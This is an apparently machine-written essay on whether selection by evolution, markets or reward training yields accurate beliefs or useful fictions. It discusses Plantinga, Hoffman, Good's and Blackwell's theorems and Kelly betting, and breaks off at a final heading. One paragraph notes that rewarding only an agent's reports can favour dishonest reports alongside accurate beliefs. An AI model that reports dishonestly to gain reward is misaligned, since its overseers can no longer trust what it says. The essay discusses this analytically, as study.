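# Does selection for success produce true beliefs or useful fictions?

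## What selection acts on, and what counts as a true belief

Animals, investors and trained computer programs all have internal states that represent things in the world and guide their behavior. Selection is any process that keeps or strengthens agents, or parts of agents, according to how well they perform. It acts on animals through evolution, on investors through gains and losses, and on programs through training on a score. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists have asked whether selection tends to make these internal states accurate, or whether it can just as well produce errors that happen to improve performance.

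Consider a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools, where the eggs hatch only if the water is neither too fresh nor too salty. The example comes from Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, who call it a toy. Let salinity run over eleven levels, and let a clutch laid at each level yield, from the freshest pool to the saltiest, 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 surviving young. (Berke and colleagues give this series as a sample payoff when they set up their simulations.)

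Suppose one frog has something like a gauge that registers how salty each pool is, and it heads for the middle of the scale. Another frog registers only whether a pool is good or bad for eggs, so it can't tell a pool at level 2 from one at level 10. Offered pools at levels 2, 6 and 10, both frogs choose level 6, and each leaves twenty young. Their inner difference has no effect on the next generation, because selection acts on the choice of pool and affects whatever produces that choice only through the choice itself. A gauge that used more energy would put its owner at a disadvantage, but only because of the energy, whatever the gauge registered.

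### Selection in evolution, in markets and in training

Evolution selects among variants of a heritable trait. If a variant makes up a share q of the population, and w is its rate of survival and reproduction relative to the average, its share in the next generation is q′ = wq. Berke and colleagues simulate this process with a thousand artificial agents, each with a fixed mapping from eleven resource levels to two colours. For a hundred rounds, the agents choose among resources by colour and collect payoffs. They then leave copies of themselves in proportion to their total payoff, and each colour assignment has a one in a thousand chance of flipping when copied. The procedure never scores how accurately the colours represent the resource levels.

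In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) describe market selection as the movement of wealth towards decision rules that earn higher returns. They warn that the comparison with biology breaks down when it is extended to genes and their transmission. The idea goes back at least to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that a firm will prosper whenever it happens to behave as a rational profit-maximiser would, whatever determines its behaviour. On this view the firm's managers, like the frog, can succeed without holding true beliefs.

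Reinforcement learning is training by reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which an agent repeatedly observes the current state, acts, and receives a reward and a new state, and training aims to increase the total reward over the long run. Typically, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a single system, and nothing reproduces.

These processes share much of their mathematics. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank writes them all as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). θ stands for traits or parameters, f for the slope of performance with respect to them, M for a rescaling of the step, b for influences such as momentum, and ξ for noise. In natural selection, θ is a population average, which changes because some variants become more common. In most machine learning, it is one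 set of parameters, which the algorithm changes directly. Frank offers the equation as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot be used to determine what any of these processes will produce. The similarity also has limits. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), some reinforcement learning methods follow the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, with the values of actions in place of payoffs, but other common methods do not necessarily follow it.

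The same work also draws a parallel with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. This is the algebra of q′ = wq with a different multiplier, since a hypothesis gains weight because it predicted what happened, while a lineage of frogs gains because its members laid eggs in the right pools.

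Some selective processes contain both kinds of multiplier, which matters more for truth than whether they copy or adjust. Evolution rewards only reproduction. Markets tie success closely to prediction because a bet pays according to what happens, and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) specifies conditions under which that tie holds and others under which it can fail. In reinforcement learning, the tie depends on the design. "Model-free" methods learn the best actions directly from reward, whereas in "model-based" methods, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, feedback from the environment improves both the agent's behaviour and a separate model of that environment. Large language models learn first by predicting text and then from rewards. When such a system has accurate internal models, we have to ask whether prediction or reward produced them.

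Selection also works at different speeds. In frogs it takes generations, while a training run can make an enormous number of adjustments in days. Markets trade by the second, but *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) found, in a model with realistic numbers, that selection against investors with wrong beliefs is "excessively slow". Survival in that model also depends on patience and attitude to risk, so an investor can outlast better-informed rivals for reasons unrelated to belief.

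### Beliefs, payoffs and policies

A representation is an internal state that varies with the state of the world. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* treats it as a function from world states to percepts. Any such function sorts world states into cells, one for each percept. A belief is a representation that an agent takes to be accurate and is ready to act on. Beliefs can be true or false, and they come in degrees. An agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible world states after seeing the evidence.

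The payoff function specifies how much success each state of the world, or each action in it, brings the agent. The series of eleven numbers above is one. Hoffman and Singh (2012) stress that payoff depends on the organism, its condition and the type of action, as well as on the world. A frog with no eggs to lay gains nothing from level 6.

Posterior and payoff function together give the expected payoff of an action, which is the average of its payoffs in the possible states, with each state weighted by its probability. For action a and evidence e,

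E(a) = Σ P(w | e) · u(w, a),

where the sum runs over world states w and u is the payoff function. Suppose a murky reading leaves the frog undecided between level 2 and level 10 for one pool, at even odds, while another pool is certainly at level 4. The murky pool has an expected payoff of ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2, against 15 for the other. Yet the *average salinity* of the murky pool, given the frog's posterior, is level 6, the best there is. A frog that acted on this average would lay its eggs where nearly all of them die, with nothing wrong in its probabilities. Failure does not show that a belief was mistaken, any more than success shows that it was right.

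An agent turns beliefs into action through its policy, the rule that maps its observations and goal to what it does. In machine learning, this rule usually assigns a probability to each available action. A language model's actions are the possible next pieces of text, so *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats "model" and "policy" as interchangeable.

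A world model is more demanding. It is information inside an agent from which one can predict how actions would affect the agent's environment. If a frog could divert a freshwater stream into a bad pool, the frog with the gauge would have the information to work out whether that would help. The other frog would not, because its signal for "bad" is the same whether the pool is too salty or too fresh.

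### Four ways to fall short of full accuracy

An organism's senses miss some information entirely. The frog may be unable to sense a pollutant in the water, just as people cannot sense X-rays. Nobody in the debate treats such gaps as evidence that perception is inaccurate. Even *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), which argues that selection does not favour accurate percepts, requires only that such percepts depict reality accurately "if not exhaustively".

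A coarse representation merges states that the agent could have told apart. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) separates this from missing information by giving its model agents a sensory filter, which fixes the distinctions available, and then a representation, which fixes the distinctions retained. Its main example shows that a representation with more distinctions can be less useful than one with fewer. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the left digit. One representation groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. It retains one bit of information and allows a correct answer every time. Another merges 00 with 10 and keeps the remaining two states apart. It retains more information, 1.5 bits on average, but allows at most 75% correct answers. The first does better because it keeps the distinction the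 task requires, although adding distinctions to a given representation never lowers its best possible score if they carry no penalty. One standard for choosing distinctions is to keep exactly those that an agent's range of tasks requires, which Dalla Riva calls "ecological veridicality".

A systematically biased representation, by contrast, gets values wrong. A contributor to a 2019 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports recalls an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal registers a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and is more likely to survive as a result. If the animal shrinks all distances in the same proportion, nearer things still look nearer. As a real case, the same contributor cites work by Adrienne Prettyman on inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart.

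Scrambling destroys the order. If a frog's sensations for salt levels 3 and 9 were swapped, it would lose no information, since every level would still have its own sensation, but the order of the sensations would no longer match the order of the salt levels. Berke and colleagues use order as the criterion of veridicality, as did the earlier simulations they set out to test. With two colours, red for levels 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11 is crude but counts as veridical, whereas red for 1 to 3, green for 4 to 8 and red again for 9 to 11 doesn't count. Only about one in a hundred of the 2,048 possible two-colour mappings meet this criterion.

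Much of the dispute over whether evolution hides the truth comes from using "false" to mean coarse, biased or scrambled. The second mapping is in effect that of the frog that registers only good and bad. If the frog's red signal represents salinity, it scrambles the order by grouping the freshest pools with the saltiest, but if it represents eggs' chances of survival, it is coarse and correct.

Donald Hoffman, the cognitive scientist behind the best-known argument that perception is not veridical, and the philosopher Jonathan Cohen disputed this point in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019). Hoffman holds that one can judge veridicality from structure alone, by asking whether relations among percepts mirror relations in the world, without first deciding what the percepts are about. In Hoffman's view, perception cannot be veridical about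 payoffs, because they vanish when the organism does. Cohen answers that having a hand also depends on the organism, yet people perceive their hands. Cohen adds that vision preserves the order of sizes only down to the limit of its resolution, but few would conclude that it fails to represent size. Hoffman replies that the mathematics allows for worlds of any resolution, including coarse ones. This reply addresses the objection about resolution but does not settle what the frog's red signal represents, and whether the signal is false depends on what it represents.

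A veridical representation is accurate about the world. It can be coarse or leave things out, but it does not bias or scramble what it includes. A useful fiction is a false belief or distorted model that makes its holder *more* successful than an accurate one would. The frog that knows only good from bad does not have a useful fiction, even on Hoffman's reading, because it does only as well as the frog that has the gauge.

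### Perception, belief and report

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, believes they are equal, and may tell a friend that they are equal or that they are not. Perception, belief and report can therefore differ in one person at the same time, and selection can affect each differently.

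Berke and colleagues simulate the evolution of *perception*, as does the work they answer. Both treat perception as a fixed mapping from stimulus to percept, but leave the use of the percept flexible. A distorted mapping need not produce false *beliefs*, since an agent can learn to correct for it, as the person with the ruler does. How far such correction can go is disputed. In the exchange on Leiter Reports, Pendaran Roberts asks why selection would distort the senses but spare the mathematical and logical reasoning needed to establish the distortion.

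A report is what an agent says it believes, and its payoff depends on what its audience believes. An investor who correctly expects a share to fall profits from selling it, but may also profit from announcing that it will rise. Selection can therefore favour accurate beliefs and dishonest reports at the same time, and a process that rewards only what an agent says acts on the reports first.

### Two opposed intuitions

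One argument that selection favors true beliefs is that errors can be fatal. In an example from Berke and colleagues, someone who sees a rabbit where there is a tiger may be killed. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* describes the everyday assumption that we see one thing as farther away than another because it *is* farther away. Accurate information is also useful for unforeseen purposes, whereas an error that helps with one task may do harm in the next. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper on bees and bats, accepts that shortcuts are enough for some tasks but argues that vision requires accurate internal models of the surroundings.

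The opposing intuition starts from the first frog, which had no extra young as a result of knowing that level 2 differs from level 10. A brain has better uses for its limited capacity. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine by hiding its circuits, and writes in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) that natural selection "selects for fitness not truth". On this view, accurate perceptions survive only where accuracy happens to coincide with what increases fitness. Hoffman writes that people should still take their perceptions seriously and keep away from cliffs and snakes, because perceptions evolved to keep us alive, but doesn't think this is a reason to take them literally.

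## How false beliefs and matching desires can yield successful behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs and desires together. Someone who believes there is a bear in a cave will stay out if they want a quiet night, and go in if they want to hunt the bear. A change in belief can therefore leave behaviour unchanged if a change in desire offsets it. This means agents can do the right thing for entirely wrong reasons, and a process that selects only on behaviour cannot directly remove them.

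In the best-known case, from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's *Evolution versus Naturalism*, a prehistoric hominid named Paul meets a hungry tiger and survives by running away. He may run because he fears for his life. But he would also run if he wanted a tiger to eat him, thought this one unlikely to do it, and went to look for a likelier one. He would run if he wanted to pet the tiger and believed that running away was the best way to pet it, or if he mistook the tiger for the starting signal of a race he hoped to win.

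Two false beliefs can also offset each other without any strange desire. In *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, Nanay (2023) describes someone who mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger, believes tigers are delicious, and so gets a good meal. A person who correctly recognises a tiger but thinks tigers love to be teased will do much worse.

### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

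Plantinga uses Paul in a larger argument against holding two views at once. Naturalism (N) is the view that there is no God or anything like God. The second view (E) is that human minds evolved in the way current evolutionary theory describes. The argument also needs a third claim (R), that human cognitive faculties such as memory, perception and reasoning are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. It runs as follows:

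1. Given N and E, the probability of R is low, or else nobody can estimate it.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to withhold belief in R.
3. That reason extends to every belief their faculties produce, and no argument can remove it, because any argument would rely on the same faculties.
4. The belief in N and E is one of those beliefs, so nobody who understands the argument can rationally hold it.

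Plantinga does not object to evolution itself, since a God could have guided it towards reliable minds. To support the second step, he imagines a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and makes at least some of the instruments unreliable. A buyer who learned this would stop trusting the thermometer's reading, even without knowing how many were unreliable.

For the first step, Plantinga considers creatures like us on another planet and lists four ways in which their beliefs might relate to their behaviour. Beliefs might not cause behaviour at all. They might cause it through the physical properties of neurons, while their *content*, which is what the creature believes, makes no difference. They might cause it through their content but do harm. Or they might cause it through their content and help. Plantinga sets the harmful case aside as very unlikely, merges the first two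 into a single case in which content has no effect, and gives that case a probability of 0.7. R then has a probability of 0.2 if content has no effect and 0.9 if it has a helpful one, so

P(R | N & E) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Plantinga calls the idea of a real calculation "laughable" and wants only the rough result, a probability below one half. That result depends much more on the claim that the content of beliefs has no effect than on the story of Paul and the tiger. The story belongs to the case in which beliefs work through their content and help, and there Plantinga concedes a probability of 0.9. The total is low because he gives a probability of 0.7 to the case in which content has no effect. At even odds between the two cases, the total would be 0.55.

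Plantinga argues that if a belief is a structure of neurons, it helps its owner because of the movements those neurons cause, and they would cause the same movements whether the belief was true or false. He concludes that each belief has about an even chance of being true. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters are true is then below 10⁻⁵⁸.

### Whether truth affects success

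The same movements do not guarantee the same success, as Boudry and Vlerick (2014) show in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* with the example of a hominid who believes that a mushroom is not poisonous. He eats the mushroom whether or not the belief is true, but if it is false, the mushroom makes him ill. The truth of the belief matters to selection because selection depends on the results of an act.

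Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, find a related error in the reasoning about probabilities. If we already know that a set of beliefs produces adaptive behaviour, learning that the beliefs are true may not help us predict whether they will evolve. But true beliefs could still be more likely to evolve than false ones. They compare this to using a barometer to predict rain. A low reading doesn't help if we already know a storm is coming, but it is still a good sign of rain for anyone who doesn't know about the storm.

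Suppose half of all candidate beliefs are true, and a true belief leads to a helpful act 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Then 80% of the beliefs that lead to helpful acts are true. With 1,000 independent beliefs of this kind, the probability that at least three quarters are true is above 99.9%. Plantinga gets a tiny probability because he assumes that truth makes no difference to success, which is the point in dispute, and treats the beliefs as independent, although a single faculty may produce hundreds of them.

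Boudry and Vlerick respond to the 0.7 by arguing that a brain state's content can't simply be swapped for another. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Law. If some inner state, combined with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south, then it is probably the belief that there is water five miles south, rather than five miles north. On this account, what a state makes its owner do helps settle what the state is about, so selection on behaviour affects content even if content itself causes nothing. Many philosophers accept some link of this kind but disagree about how tight it is, so the reply weakens the case for 0.7 without providing an alternative number.

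Fitelson and Sober also reject the step from a low probability to a reason for doubt. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it has no reason to think that the pack was rigged. Similarly, someone who accepts N and E may have other grounds for R. And a reason to doubt that 90% of our beliefs are true would not be a reason to doubt that half of them are, and half may be enough to keep a well-supported theory. Plantinga would answer that any further grounds for R come from the same faculties that are in doubt. Fitelson and Sober grant that nobody can refute a doubt that sweeping, but add that a believer in God who uses reason to defend reason is in the same position.

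### What one false belief costs across several tasks

Plantinga admits that it is easier to imagine a false belief behind one of Paul's acts than to imagine his whole life going well when most of his beliefs are false. Suppose Paul believes tigers are harmless and has the ordinary desire to keep himself and his child alive. One odd desire, to run whenever he sees a tiger, is enough to save him at the first meeting, but he also uses the belief in other situations, which may require more odd desires.

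| Situation | Right act | What Paul needs to offset the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| A tiger approaches | Run | A desire to run whenever he sees a tiger |
| Fresh tiger tracks lead into a dry cave | Sleep elsewhere | A dislike of sleeping near tracks |
| His child walks towards a tiger | Fetch the child | A horror of children touching fur, stronger than the desire to run |
| A tiger stands beyond an impassable gorge, with ripe fruit on Paul's side | Stay and eat | An exception to the desire to run |

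Paul needs a separate compensation for each of the four tasks, and he needs the last two partly because the first gets in the way. A neighbour who believes that tigers kill whatever they can reach needs none of them. Ten false beliefs that each affected four tasks could require up to forty compensations, and every new situation might require another. If each of Paul's four compensations had an independent one in ten chance of arising, all four would arise together in one case in ten thousand. Selection could also add them one at a time, but until it had added all four, Paul's descendants would do worse in every situation not yet covered. Correcting the one false belief would cover all four situations. Berke and colleagues use simulations to apply a similar test to perception, with many goals instead of many situations.

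A single general desire to act towards tigers as though they were dangerous could compensate for Paul's false beliefs in both the cave and the gorge only if he knew what a dangerous tiger could do in each place. He would then still have the accurate information, but as part of a desire.

Boudry and Vlerick also argue that once a lineage uses beliefs to direct its actions, those beliefs have to be roughly true in the situations that matter for survival. Bacteria do well without beliefs, just as most organisms do well without wings, but a bird whose ancestors came to depend on flight needs wings that work. *Naturalism Defeated*, a collection of essays on Plantinga's argument, includes a similar reply: creatures that regularly find food, mates and safety probably rely on accurate representations of their surroundings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further, holding that nothing in evolutionary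 or biological thinking even suggests that cognition has any proper function except to arrive at true beliefs. Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023) quote this remark in *Fusions of Consciousness* in order to oppose it.

Plantinga answers by making the falsehood systematic. Suppose Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch, and can refer to them only as witches. His beliefs then take the form "that witch is by the river" or "this witch is good to eat". All of these beliefs are false, but he needs no compensating desires, because nothing he does depends on whether a thing is a witch.

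This preserves the claim that most of a successful agent's beliefs could be false, but only by making the false part irrelevant to behaviour. Paul still knows where the tiger is, how fast it moves and what will happen if he stays. His model of the world is accurate except for one mistaken word attached to everything in it. Nanay argues that selection favours accuracy in the representations that guide movement, such as where an apple is, how wide a grip it needs and how heavy it will be. Even if Paul wants to pet the tiger, he has to know which direction leads away from it in order to escape.

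Fitelson and Sober object that Plantinga counts the belief systems we can imagine, while selection acts only on variants that actually occur. Machine guns might help zebras repel lions very well, but selection could not favour them because no ancestral zebra had one. Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that whole systems of witch beliefs were ever available to selection. Plantinga's best evidence that such systems were available is religion, which is nearly universal and which naturalists regard as false but useful. Religion makes it plausible that selection can preserve false beliefs about spirits, but it is weak evidence that selection could preserve false beliefs about the distance to a tiger.

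### Which beliefs evolution can vouch for

The contrast between spirits and tigers suggests that we should ask about reliability one subject at a time. Fitelson and Sober also give a mathematical reason for doing so. If evolutionary theory gave a probability of 0.99 to the right degree of reliability in each of a hundred independent subjects, the probability of getting all of them right would be only about 0.37, and this low probability would not count against the theory.

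In *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?*, Griffiths and Wilkins (2010) call a link between truth and evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle that Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. They find such a link for commonsense beliefs, such as those about where bodies are and what other people know, and indirectly for science, because people can use commonsense faculties to check scientific methods and evidence. They find none for moral or religious beliefs. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, by Wilkins and Griffiths, argues against religious beliefs on the grounds that the leading accounts of how they evolved explain their effects on reproduction without mentioning whether they are true. Moral beliefs have another possible defence, because they may not have to match anything external to be true.

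Wilkins and Griffiths also think it is confused to ask whether a mind evolved to track truth *or* to track fitness. Some frogs signal by waving a leg, and biologists can sensibly ask whether this evolved because it is silent or because it works beside noisy streams. But they can't sensibly ask whether it evolved because it works beside noisy streams or because it increases fitness, since working beside noisy streams is a way of increasing fitness. Tracking truth is also a way of increasing fitness, and is probably the main reason that humans have a brain that makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses 20% of its oxygen. But tracking truth takes energy that an organism could use for other things. In their account, an organism tracks truth optimally if it gets as much relevant truth as it can with the energy it can spare, and tolerates no more error than it needs to.

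That standard is compatible with being wrong most of the time. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, makes this point with experiments by John Garcia and colleagues. They gave rats food or water with a distinctive taste, then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided the taste, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not come to avoid the cage or pellets of a particular size. They behaved as if they believed that anything with that taste would make them deathly ill, which was false. Stich suspects that most illnesses of wild rats also have causes other than food, but he has no data on this.

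Suppose a rat falls ill a hundred times, each time after an unfamiliar meal, and the meal caused forty of the illnesses. If the rat blames the meal every time, it forms forty true beliefs and sixty false ones, but it learns to avoid every food that harmed it. A rat that waited for several bad meals before blaming a food would have a higher proportion of true beliefs but might well die sooner. Nanay, following Peter Godfrey-Smith, distinguishes the probability that something is true given that the animal believes it, which is reliability in Plantinga's sense, from the probability that the animal believes something given that it is true. Garcia's rats do poorly on the first and well on the second. Wilkins and Griffiths can still say that such a rat's mind evolved to track poison, even though Stich can say that most of its beliefs about poison are false.

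### What a policy leaves open

Paul's case has a formal counterpart in computer science, where researchers want programs to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume an observer that knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so it can already predict every act. The observer has to split the policy into a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into acts and contains all the person's rationality and bias, including any false beliefs. The split is correct only if p(R) = π.

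Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. A perfect record of Paul's behaviour is therefore compatible with his wanting nothing and acting by rote, with his wanting at each moment exactly the act he performs, and with his wanting the opposite and always choosing what he wants least.

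Preferring the simplest account is unlikely to exclude the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They prove that the absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible in any programming language that handles a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible account is longer, because it has to include the strength of each human bias in each situation. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. The observer therefore needs assumptions that watching people cannot supply, about what they are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

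The double reversal also works on beliefs, which limits what the table of Paul's compensations can prove. Suppose Paul correctly gives himself a 90% chance of living if he runs and 10% if he stays, and values life at 1 and death at 0. Running is then worth 0.9 to him and staying 0.1. If we swap life and death in both his beliefs and his desires, he thinks running brings a 90% chance of death, but he values death at 1 and life at 0, so running is still worth 0.9 and staying 0.1. The same holds for every choice between life and death, both at the cave and at the gorge, so one systematic swap can replace all the separate compensations.

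The exchange becomes harder to maintain when Paul stops running and finds himself alive. To go on as before, he has to mistake being alive for being dead, so the exchange must also extend to his perception and memory. By then it is doubtful that he has any false beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick compare the case to a calculator whose printed labels for 3 and 4 have been swapped. The circuits still add correctly, and each key represents the number it contributes to the sum, whatever its label. If beliefs get their content the same way, then the state we called Paul's belief that he will die is in fact a belief that he will live.

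We can therefore learn very little about an agent's beliefs from its success at a single task. Success at many tasks that use the same information makes piecemeal compensation unlikely, but it cannot rule out idle falsehoods such as the belief in witches. It can rule out a systematic exchange only if we also have a theory of what gives beliefs their content. Knowing the agent's goals would let us infer much more, because under certain conditions we could then recover a world model from its policy. But we cannot infer those goals just from the process that selected the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. A frog that leaves twenty young, for example, may have wanted only a pool that felt right.

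## Why bets reward accurate probabilities

We cannot infer an agent's beliefs from its success, but we can ask how much it gains from better beliefs if its goal stays fixed and it always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff.

### The value of free evidence

Suppose a frog wants as many surviving young as possible and must choose between two pools. The clear pool is known to be at salt level 4, which yields 15 young. The murky pool is equally likely to be at level 2, which yields 2, or at level 6, which yields 20, so its expected payoff is 11. A frog that has to choose at once takes the clear pool. A frog that can taste the murky water first takes the murky pool if it is at level 6 and the clear pool otherwise, which raises its expected payoff to ½ · 20 + ½ · 15 = 17.5. If the clear pool were at level 6, tasting the murky water would add nothing, because no result could change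 the frog's choice.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result: free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that will use it well. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof takes a few lines. Let a* be the best act on the agent's present probabilities, P(e) the probability that it will observe evidence e, and E(a | e) the expected payoff of act a once it has observed e. The agent's present probabilities are the average of those it might hold after looking, so choosing now is worth

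Σ P(e) · E(a* | e).

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each e, which is worth

Σ P(e) · maxₐ E(a | e).

The agent can still choose a* after any observation, so each term in the lower sum is at least as large as the matching term in the upper sum. The lower sum is strictly larger if some possible observation would make another act better than a*.

David Blackwell's theorem compares two sources of evidence. Signal B is a "garbling" of signal A if someone who had only A could produce B from it, perhaps by rolling dice, but without looking at the world again. For example, the sense that registers only good and bad pools is a garbling of the salinity gauge. When B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A can imitate whatever a user of B would do, so A is at least as good for every task. Conversely, if B is not a garbling of A, B is better for some task. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent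 Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the comparison to signals with infinitely many possible values. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) gives a slightly stronger version, in which the agent's options and initial probabilities stay fixed and only its payoffs vary.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. In the earlier example with the states 00, 01, 10 and 11, the representation that merged 00 with 10 retained more bits but was less useful for identifying the left-hand digit. It always identifies the right-hand digit, while guesses about that digit from the other representation are no better than chance. Neither representation is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the task.

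Both theorems rest on assumptions that can fail. Gathering the evidence must not reduce the agent's success. If the time spent tasting left the frog with three fewer young, it would do better not to taste. Others must not react to what the agent knows, since rivals who can tell what it believes may exploit that. The agent must also use the evidence soundly, because if a false belief offsets another fault, correcting only the belief may do harm.

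Finally, the agent needs correct probabilities for how the evidence arises. Good's proof uses the agent's own probabilities throughout, so it shows only that the agent expects to gain. Suppose that murky water at level 2 tastes like level 6, water at level 6 tastes like level 2, and the frog doesn't know this. It then moves to the murky pool exactly when it should stay away, and averages ½ · 2 + ½ · 15 = 8.5 young, fewer than the 15 it would have had without tasting.

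Even when all these assumptions hold, rough probabilities are often good enough. Without a taste, the frog should choose the murky pool only if it gives level 6 a probability above 13/18, or about 0.72. A frog that puts this probability at 0.1 and another that puts it at 0.7 make the same choice, so selection favours neither. Selection can favour the more accurate of two nearby probabilities only if they lead to different acts, as they do when an agent can vary how much it stakes.

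### Bets whose winnings compound

In 1956 John Kelly analysed a gambler who bets on race after race and reinvests everything. As *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) sets out the scheme, the gambler divides all her wealth among the horses in each race, with a fraction f(x) on horse x. If x wins, the bookmaker pays o(x) for each unit staked on it, so her wealth changes by the factor f(x) · o(x). Over many races, horse x wins a share p(x) of the time, and the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

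G(f) = Σ p(x) · ln[f(x) · o(x)]

per race. Now compare a gambler who stakes in proportion to the true probabilities p with one who stakes in proportion to beliefs q. The odds cancel, which leaves

G(p) − G(q) = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x) / q(x)] = D(p‖q).

This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the beliefs from the truth. It is never negative. Because ln y is at most y − 1 for any positive y, −D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln[q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ [q(x) − p(x)], which is zero. The divergence is zero only when q = p. So whatever odds the bookmaker offers, a gambler who bets in proportion to the true probabilities grows their wealth at least as fast in the long run as anyone else.

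Suppose a coin lands heads with a true chance of 0.6. One bettor believes 0.6, and a rival believes 0.8. On average, the rival's log wealth falls behind by 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105 per round. Over 50 rounds this adds up to about 5.23, so the accurate bettor typically ends up with e^5.23, or about 187, times the rival's wealth. Luck can still put the rival ahead, with a probability of 60% after one round and about 5% after fifty.

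If the odds double every winning stake and each bettor starts with 100, their prospects after 50 rounds are as follows:

| | Believes 0.6 | Believes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per round (natural logarithm) | 0.020 | −0.085 |
| Typical wealth | 274 | 1.5 |
| Average wealth over all possible runs | 711 | 28,900 |

The overconfident bettor nearly always ends up poor, but has by far the higher average return because a few very lucky runs bring in enormous sums. Anyone who ranked the two bettors by expected return would therefore pick the wrong one as the likely survivor.

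A gambler's absolute success also depends on how accurate the bookmaker is. If the bookmaker sets odds as though the probabilities were m, the gambler's growth rate is D(p‖m) − D(p‖q), the bookmaker's distance from the truth minus her own (*Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, 2023). Against a bookmaker who put the probability of heads at 0.3, even the rival who puts it at 0.8 would gain about 0.087 per round. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long-run betting, likewise describes the task as finding an edge relative to the market. It notes that the professional gambler Bill Benter staked less than Kelly's formula recommends, to allow for errors in his own estimates.

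The reward for being close to the truth also depends on how people bet. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that a trader can profit without being more accurate than the bookmaker. Suppose a home win and an away win are equally likely, but the bookmaker gives a home win a probability of 0.6 and the trader gives it 0.4. Both are equally far from the truth, so a trader who used Kelly's scheme would gain nothing in the long run. But a trader who bet one unit on the away team every time would receive 2.5 units half the time, an average profit of 25%. With flat stakes, the trader only needs to err in the opposite direction from the bookmaker to profit, and a trader with the correct belief would place the same bet and make the same profit.

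Kelly's penalty depends on how a bettor stakes money, so beliefs matter only through their effect on the stakes. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) extends the result to continuously traded assets, where the growth a portfolio loses equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those under which the portfolio would be the best choice. The portfolio's owner need not believe those probabilities. An investor who believed that an outcome had a probability of 0.8, but timidly staked as if it were 0.6, would do as well as one who believed it was 0.6 and staked accordingly, just as Paul's odd desires could make up for his odd beliefs.

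Kelly's result and Good's combine when a gambler gets a tip about the coming race. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) shows that, when the odds match each horse's overall frequency of winning, her wealth grows at a rate equal to the mutual information between tip and outcome, minus the average relative entropy of her posterior from the correct one. Mutual information measures how much the tip reduces uncertainty on average. If she misreads the tips badly enough, the second term exceeds the first, and she would have done better to ignore them.

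### Organisms in changeable environments

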